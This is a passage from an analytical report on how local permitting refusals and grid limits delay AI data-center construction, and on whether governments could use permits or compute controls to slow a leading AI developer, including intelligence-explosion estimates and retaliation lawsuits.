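A company can order transformers while it waits for a rezoning, so the two waits often overlap. Permits cause much shorter delays than the grid does, but a refused rezoning may be permanent, unlike a late transformer delivery.

Labor and chips are harder to rank. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) reports that the boom is straining builders in hubs such as Virginia and Texas, where suppliers are mostly local. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that chips could become the main shortage as more buildings open.

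Ordinary construction problems delayed the Nebius site in Vineland, New Jersey. Its developer, DataOne, planned to finish the first 50 megawatts in four months. Late deliveries added two months, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than putting up the building. SemiAnalysis estimates that the work took 10 or 11 months in all.

Other delays have several causes, so counting them entirely as permitting delays would be misleading. At a site in Denton, Texas, Core Scientific was late delivering capacity to the cloud company CoreWeave, and reported permitting problems, bad weather and design changes required by new Nvidia hardware. SemiAnalysis suspects that an exploding transformer also contributed.

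### The Stargate campus in New Mexico

Permits have clearly delayed at least one large AI campus. Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is part of Stargate, the group of data centers that Oracle and other companies are building for OpenAI. Its developers planned to power it with its own gas turbines, and Knuhtsen and colleagues show how separate approvals combined to delay it.

The developer divided the turbines into two power plants and applied for a minor-source air permit for each. It asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just under the 250-ton threshold. Counted as a single source, the plants would have had a combined limit of nearly 500 tons. State reviewers found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and questioned whether the proposed limits were enforceable. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a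 hearing and postponed its decision from April to July.

Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and proposed fuel cells instead, which would emit about 37 tons a year. The review led to a much cleaner design, but the fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline. The State Land Office had already refused in March to let the pipeline cross state land. Federal regulators then objected that the pipeline lacked clearance from the state's historic-preservation office, and in May they opened a full review.

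In June, Oracle still told investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects the first power in 2029, a delay of about two years. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects a large amount of computing there earlier, by the last quarter of 2028.

Even so, Oracle and OpenAI have not abandoned the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* found active development at all seven US Stargate sites, including the one in Michigan that Saline Township initially rejected. At least three of the seven will burn gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. SemiAnalysis concludes that opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size but can add months at each step. In New Mexico, these delays may add up to years.

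### Where refused projects went

No public dataset tracks refused projects until they open elsewhere or are abandoned. The original Data Center Watch report allows a small test because it describes what the developer of each of its six blocked projects did next, up to March 2025.

| Blocked project | Value | When it stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tract, Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona | $14 billion | May 2024 | Similar project nearby, announced in August 2024 |
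| Diode Ventures, Peculiar, Missouri | $1.5 billion | October 2024 | None reported |
| Provident, Chesterton, Indiana | $1.3 billion | June 2024 | Proposal in neighboring Burns Harbor that summer; Provident withdrew it in October |
| DC Blox, Henrico County, Virginia | $500 million | November 2024 | Smaller plan for the same site, February 2025 |
| Headwaters, Catlett Station, Virginia | $400 million | July 2024 | None reported |
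| Roundhouse, Cascade Locks, Oregon | $100 million | July 2023 | None reported |

Half of the projects reappeared in some form, all within about three months. Those that did account for almost 90% of the blocked value, mainly because of Tract. But a project that reappears may still not be built. Provident met the same opposition in the next town, and DC Blox's second plan was a third the size of its first.

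Six projects are too few to estimate a national rate. The sample could also miss a developer that moved to another state or applied under a different company name. Some moves never enter the public record, because companies often hold land in several places and drop a site before a vote. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that developers increasingly withdraw early to avoid a public defeat that other counties could cite.

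Better-known cases turned out differently. Beale kept Project Blue's site but changed its cooling, xAI put turbines for a Memphis data center across the state line, and QTS gave up the Digital Gateway while investing elsewhere in Virginia.

Construction has also shifted between regions. In what JLL calls frontier markets, such as West Texas, Ohio and the Carolinas, capacity under construction rose from about 22 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 51 in mid-2026, or from 64% of the total to 77%. It also rose in established markets, from roughly 13 gigawatts to 15. Atlanta, with nearly 2,900 megawatts under construction, has overtaken Northern Virginia as the busiest of CBRE's eight markets.

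Some of these companies may be moving to frontier markets to avoid local opposition, but those markets also offer cheaper land and more power. The regional figures therefore can't show how much of the shift is due to refusals.

### Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin

Three earlier restrictions abroad have had more time to take effect. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, without passing a formal ban, when data centers were using about 7% of its electricity. Projects that already had approval could go ahead, including 14 data centers on state industrial land, with 768 megawatts of capacity, that the government had approved in the previous five years or so. Singapore had roughly 1 gigawatt of data centers when the pause ended in 2022 and more than 1.4 gigawatts by 2024.

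Singapore replaced the pause with a competition for a small amount of new capacity. Companies had to show that their data centers would be efficient and benefit the country's economy. In 2023 the government chose four proposals totaling about 80 megawatts, and a year later it announced plans for at least 300 megawatts more.

Much of the demand went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. The research firm DC Byte counted about 10 megawatts of data-center capacity there in 2021 and about 1.3 gigawatts in 2024, including unfinished sites. Johor also had cheap land and power, and much of its growth came after Singapore's pause ended, during the AI boom. The pause probably helped Johor get started but can't explain all the growth.

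Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped admitting new data centers for about a year, starting in July 2019. The pause was too short to show up clearly in capacity figures, because buildings that opened in 2020 already had permits. Amsterdam then limited new data centers to certain districts, set efficiency standards, and capped growth at 670 megavolt-amperes (roughly 670 megawatts) through 2030.

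The largest cloud companies mostly built outside Amsterdam. Microsoft and Google had campuses in Hollands Kroon, about 50 kilometers to the north, and Meta chose Zeewolde, to the east. Zeewolde's council approved the plan in 2021, but Meta dropped it the next year amid national opposition. The Dutch government then restricted the largest data centers to two parts of the country, which limited developers' ability to avoid Amsterdam's rules by building elsewhere.

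Dublin's limit was on new grid connections. By early 2022, the grid operator EirGrid had in effect stopped offering them to data centers in the area and did not expect to resume before 2028, but companies with existing contracts could keep expanding. Irish data centers, most of them around Dublin, increased their electricity use from about 4,000 gigawatt-hours in 2021 to about 7,000 in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. Their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% to 22%.

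Some developers looked for sites outside Dublin or in other countries, and others arranged gas connections so they could generate their own power. In December 2025 the Irish regulator adopted a policy allowing grid connections for data centers that provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

Dublin is the clearest example of why it would be a mistake to judge the American pauses too early. Electricity use by data centers grew about 75% in the three years after the restriction began, because companies were still using approvals they already had.

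### When the effect of the 2026 refusals would appear

A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Developers secured the land and main approvals for most of the capacity now under construction before the refusals of 2026. If those refusals reduce the total capacity built, the effect should appear first in construction starts, then in completed capacity around 2028 or later. SemiAnalysis's steady forecast for 2026 is good evidence that most of that year's openings were safe from the refusals, but it provides little evidence about openings in 2029.

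Rapid growth could still hide a shortage of sites. JLL reports a vacancy rate of 1% for the third year in a row, and customers are signing contracts for space due in 2028. They would probably use more data centers if developers could build them, so even a refusal that only moves a project is a setback.

Suppose the industry would otherwise complete 25 gigawatts a year, and refusals force projects totaling 5 of those gigawatts to move and open 12 months late. Every project is eventually built, so none counts as stopped, but total completed capacity stays 5 gigawatts lower than it would have been, or about ten weeks behind. If those projects were never built, the gap would grow by 5 gigawatts every year.

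How much time a developer loses by moving a project to another site depends heavily on electricity. Tract announced another site after only three months, but supplying a site with power is much harder than announcing it. A developer that gives up its place in a long grid queue may lose years, much more than one that had no connection planned. Two refusals of equal value in Data Center Watch's totals could therefore have very different effects on construction.

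## Whether a government could use permits to halt a leading AI developer

A county that refuses a permit for one data-center campus may delay the developer by a few months. To halt a leading AI company, officials would have to refuse it permits nearly everywhere it wanted to build, and even then its existing chips would keep running. No single American official has that much control over permits, but several governments acting together could slow a company considerably.

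### Computing power as a point of control

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the early case for regulating AI through *compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI models. They argued that anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and whoever holds it can shut other users out. Regulators can count chips and detect a large cluster by its size and power use. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

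Permits could constrain an AI developer because it needs data centers. Sastry and colleagues noted that a large data center costs up to several billion dollars and has to go through "a complex permitting and power allocation process". They were writing about clusters that drew dozens of megawatts. A gigawatt campus is much easier to see, its owner can't move it, and the refusal of any essential approval can keep it from opening. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026), in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, argue that competition for large sites, grid access and permits gives regions new leverage, though they want regions to use it to bargain for local investment.

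Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress among the possible uses of compute policy. But their ideas for enforcement involve the chips themselves, not refusing building permits. Examples include limiting how many chips can be networked together and requiring several parties to agree before a risky training run.

Later proposals have mostly targeted training too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls compute the most prominent lever in both legislation and proposed international agreements. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who accept oversight be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in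 *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, suggest that governments prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads inside a data center.

A building permit is a much cruder tool, because it covers a data hall whichever model runs there. The law behind each permit also limits the reasons for refusing it. A county can refuse a permit over traffic or noise, and an air agency can refuse one over emissions, but neither can refuse one because the company's models are dangerous. A government that wanted to halt a developer for that reason would need a new law or a pretext.

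Some researchers doubt that controlling large sites would be enough. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that new algorithms could let developers train frontier models on hardware spread across many sites, avoiding rules written for big clusters. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a model in which the advantage of very large AI systems over small ones shrinks over time. If that is right, halting the leading company might not stop others from reaching the same capabilities.

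### Why a halt would be incomplete

Permits mostly control new capacity. OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). All of that capacity would have kept running even if every county in the country had refused the company's next campus. Officials can sometimes shut down an operating site, but usually only for a violation there.

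A company blocked from building could also shift its existing chips from serving users to research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so it could have roughly doubled its research compute without new buildings by moving all of it to research. It would also have lost most of its revenue, so a blocked company would probably move only part of its compute.

Authority over permits is divided among bodies that often disagree. According to The Regulatory Review, utility commissions can use their control of grid connections to decide where data centers are built, and some states restrict the grounds on which towns may reject a permit. This division makes a single site easy to block, since it needs several approvals, but a company that needs only some willing places is hard to stop. A president who wanted to halt a developer could not order counties to refuse it. Federal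 policy currently favors building, and Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) reports that Washington classifies data centers as strategic infrastructure. A more centralized country could impose a halt at home more easily, but Singapore's pause did not stop companies from building across the strait in Malaysia.

The largest developers also use many sites they don't own. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates of their compute, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

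| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 | Where most of it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Its own data centers |

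Some of these figures are quite uncertain because developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch AI often has to estimate from electrical power and spending (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

When a developer rents data-center space, the permit usually belongs to the landlord, so a developer whose landlord is blocked can still look for space elsewhere, including abroad. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* suggests that a rich developer could outbid other users for a lot of existing capacity. Even a competitor may be willing to rent to it, as SpaceX now does to Anthropic and Google. However, with vacancy rates near 1%, a developer could not quickly replace several gigawatts this way.

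SpaceXAI is probably the most exposed of the five developers to permit decisions, because it built its own clusters and concentrated them around Memphis. Officials in Tennessee and Mississippi could disrupt its plans much more than OpenAI's.

Officials may also hesitate to stop a company they depend on, as the federal government did in the Southaven case, where it cited the military's use of Grok. They may still punish such a company, but they will find it hard to keep the punishment in place. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened either to ban the company as a security risk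 or to compel its services as essential to national security. He chose the ban, but his department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic, and the government later discussed using the company's new model, Mythos.

### Losing one site or a year of sites

Suppose a developer uses 2 gigawatts today and doubles its computing power every eight months, a factor of 2.8 each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI grew somewhat faster, roughly quadrupling its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. After *t* months the developer plans to have 2 × 2<sup>t/8</sup> gigawatts, or 5.7 after a year.

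In the first case, officials block one site that would have supplied 1 gigawatt by the end of the year. In the second, they block all new capacity for the year, including sites already under construction. The example assumes that capacity would otherwise grow smoothly, that every gigawatt supports the same amount of computing, and that the developer replaces the blocked capacity only in the last row.

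| Position after 12 months | Capacity | Shortfall | Time behind plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 5.7 GW | None | None |
| One site lost | 4.7 GW | 18% | 2.2 months |
| All new sites lost | 2.0 GW | 65% | 12 months |
| All new sites lost, but 1 GW rented elsewhere | 3.0 GW | 47% | 7.3 months |

The loss of one site soon matters very little. The plan is to have 16 gigawatts after two years, so if the site never opens, the developer will be only 6% short, or less than a month behind. The full halt has a lasting effect, because if growth resumes at the old rate, the developer will still be 12 months behind a year after the halt ends. It could catch up faster if it had spent the halt buying equipment and preparing sites.

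A halt aimed at one company would also weaken its position against competitors. A rival that started the year at the same size and kept growing would finish with almost three times the halted company's computing power.

The second case is much harsher than the pauses of 2026, which mostly spared projects already under way. If officials only stopped granting new approvals for a year, and an approved site took 15 months to build, the developer would lose no capacity for the first 15 months. The gap would reach 65% only after 27 months, when the developer would have 7.3 gigawatts instead of 20.7. With that much warning, it could probably find other sites.

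A developer with no new buildings could still reduce the shortfall by putting better chips in its existing ones. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI got about 40% more computing per gigawatt at the end of 2025 than a year earlier.

### Progress on fixed hardware

A company that is a year behind on hardware may be less than a year behind in AI, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the training needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of 700 since its release in 2019. They also cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds a year.

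At that rate, the developer in the example could do as much with its 2 gigawatts after a year as it could with 6 at the start. In a normal year, hardware would multiply its effective computing power by 2.8 and algorithms would multiply it by 3. The full halt would therefore remove about half of that year's doublings in effective computing power, if the algorithms kept improving as fast as before.

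Researchers disagree about whether algorithms would keep improving during a hardware halt. Companies test new algorithms by running experiments on chips, so a halt could slow that progress too. But AI systems do a growing share of the research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed largely on its own, with people giving only broad direction, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

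Chan and colleagues think AI progress could even speed up on fixed hardware. Once AI can do all the research, each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers, which then find further gains. They estimate that one leading developer's existing compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's.

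Whether this process accelerates depends on the *returns to research effort*, which measure how much efficiency rises for each 1% increase in effort, after accounting for new ideas getting harder to find. Progress speeds up if the returns are above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data. If the returns stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

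A shortage of chips for experiments is the main thing that might limit automated research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models automated research on a fixed stock of chips, but it counts only the chips that run the AI researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labor can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of staff and compute changed as the relative prices of the two changed.

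The result is an *elasticity of substitution*. More labor can make up for missing compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually holds research back however much labor is available. Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58 with their first model. In their second, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and they estimated −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the level at which adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

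The same 27 observations therefore support opposite answers. The data are also weak because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company kept the same ratio of research compute to training compute every year. They warn that if the ratio changed a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing between these models by estimating the strength of the whole feedback loop. They multiply three numbers: the return to research effort, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from more efficient algorithms. With chips and staff held fixed, progress accelerates if the product is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1.

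They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to accelerate by itself, a one-point gain would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think it is rising. The threshold is uncertain too. By the same formula, a return to research effort of 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, would lower it to about 8%, and the estimated 9% would already be enough.

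The 9% estimate is the better guide for now because it uses recent data and does not assume full automation. It suggests a hardware halt today would slow a developer substantially but not stop it. The effect would weaken as AI took over more of the research, so if a government waited until then, refusing new buildings might make little immediate difference.

### Permits as a weapon against a disfavored company

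Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed powers over AI research could let a government slow every company except one it favors. Permits are open to the same abuse. If the members of an elected board dislike a company's politics, they can nearly always find a land-use reason to refuse it a permit.

SpaceX made that accusation in a dispute over rocket launches from Vandenberg Space Force Base. In October 2024 the California Coastal Commission voted 6–4 against an Air Force plan to increase launches to 50 a year, after some members criticized Elon Musk's political views at the hearing. SpaceX sued. A federal judge allowed parts of the case to proceed, finding enough evidence that the vote had targeted the company over Musk's support for Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Settles Political Bias Suit Against California Agency*.

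The commission settled in April 2026 without admitting liability (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX, Musk Get Bias Apology From California Coastal Agency*, 2026). It apologized and agreed not to consider SpaceX's perceived political beliefs in future decisions (Courthouse News, *California Coastal Commission apologizes to SpaceX, settles retaliation lawsuit*). The commission's vote did not stop the launches, because federal law let the Air Force proceed over its objection. A company building a data center on private land would have no similar way to proceed over a county board's objection.

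Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about government contracts, but similar constitutional limits apply to permits. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the ban on Anthropic was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that officials should have given the company a chance to respond first. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. An appeal was expected (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

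A month later, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation that the Pentagon had made under another statute, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Courts evidently give the government more room when it can cite national security and a statute that fits.

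To win a retaliation case, a company generally has to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the official's decision. Under *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), the government can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. A developer would therefore struggle to challenge a zoning board that rejected its campus on farmland if planning staff had also opposed the project. It would have a much better case if the board had just approved a competitor's similar campus next door.

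Unequal treatment can be illegal even without proof of a political motive. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot easement from a homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbors. The Supreme Court let her sue because officials may not single out one person for different treatment without a rational basis.

These protections work slowly. Lin's ruling came six months after the ban, and the SpaceX case lasted about 18 months. In the example, six months without new capacity would leave the developer about 40% short of its plan. A judge can grant temporary relief sooner. Even if the company wins its case, it may get only a new hearing before the same board.

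Favoritism is even harder to challenge than punishment. Officials can help a company by not enforcing a permit rule against it, and courts seldom review such decisions. Citizen suits are one of the few checks on this, which is partly why the Justice Department's attempt to end the one against xAI matters to other developers. Sastry and colleagues recommend substantive and procedural safeguards for any control over compute. For permits, these could include written standards that apply equally to every applicant. Such standards would make it harder for officials to punish a critic, but also harder for them to stop a company they had good reason to fear.
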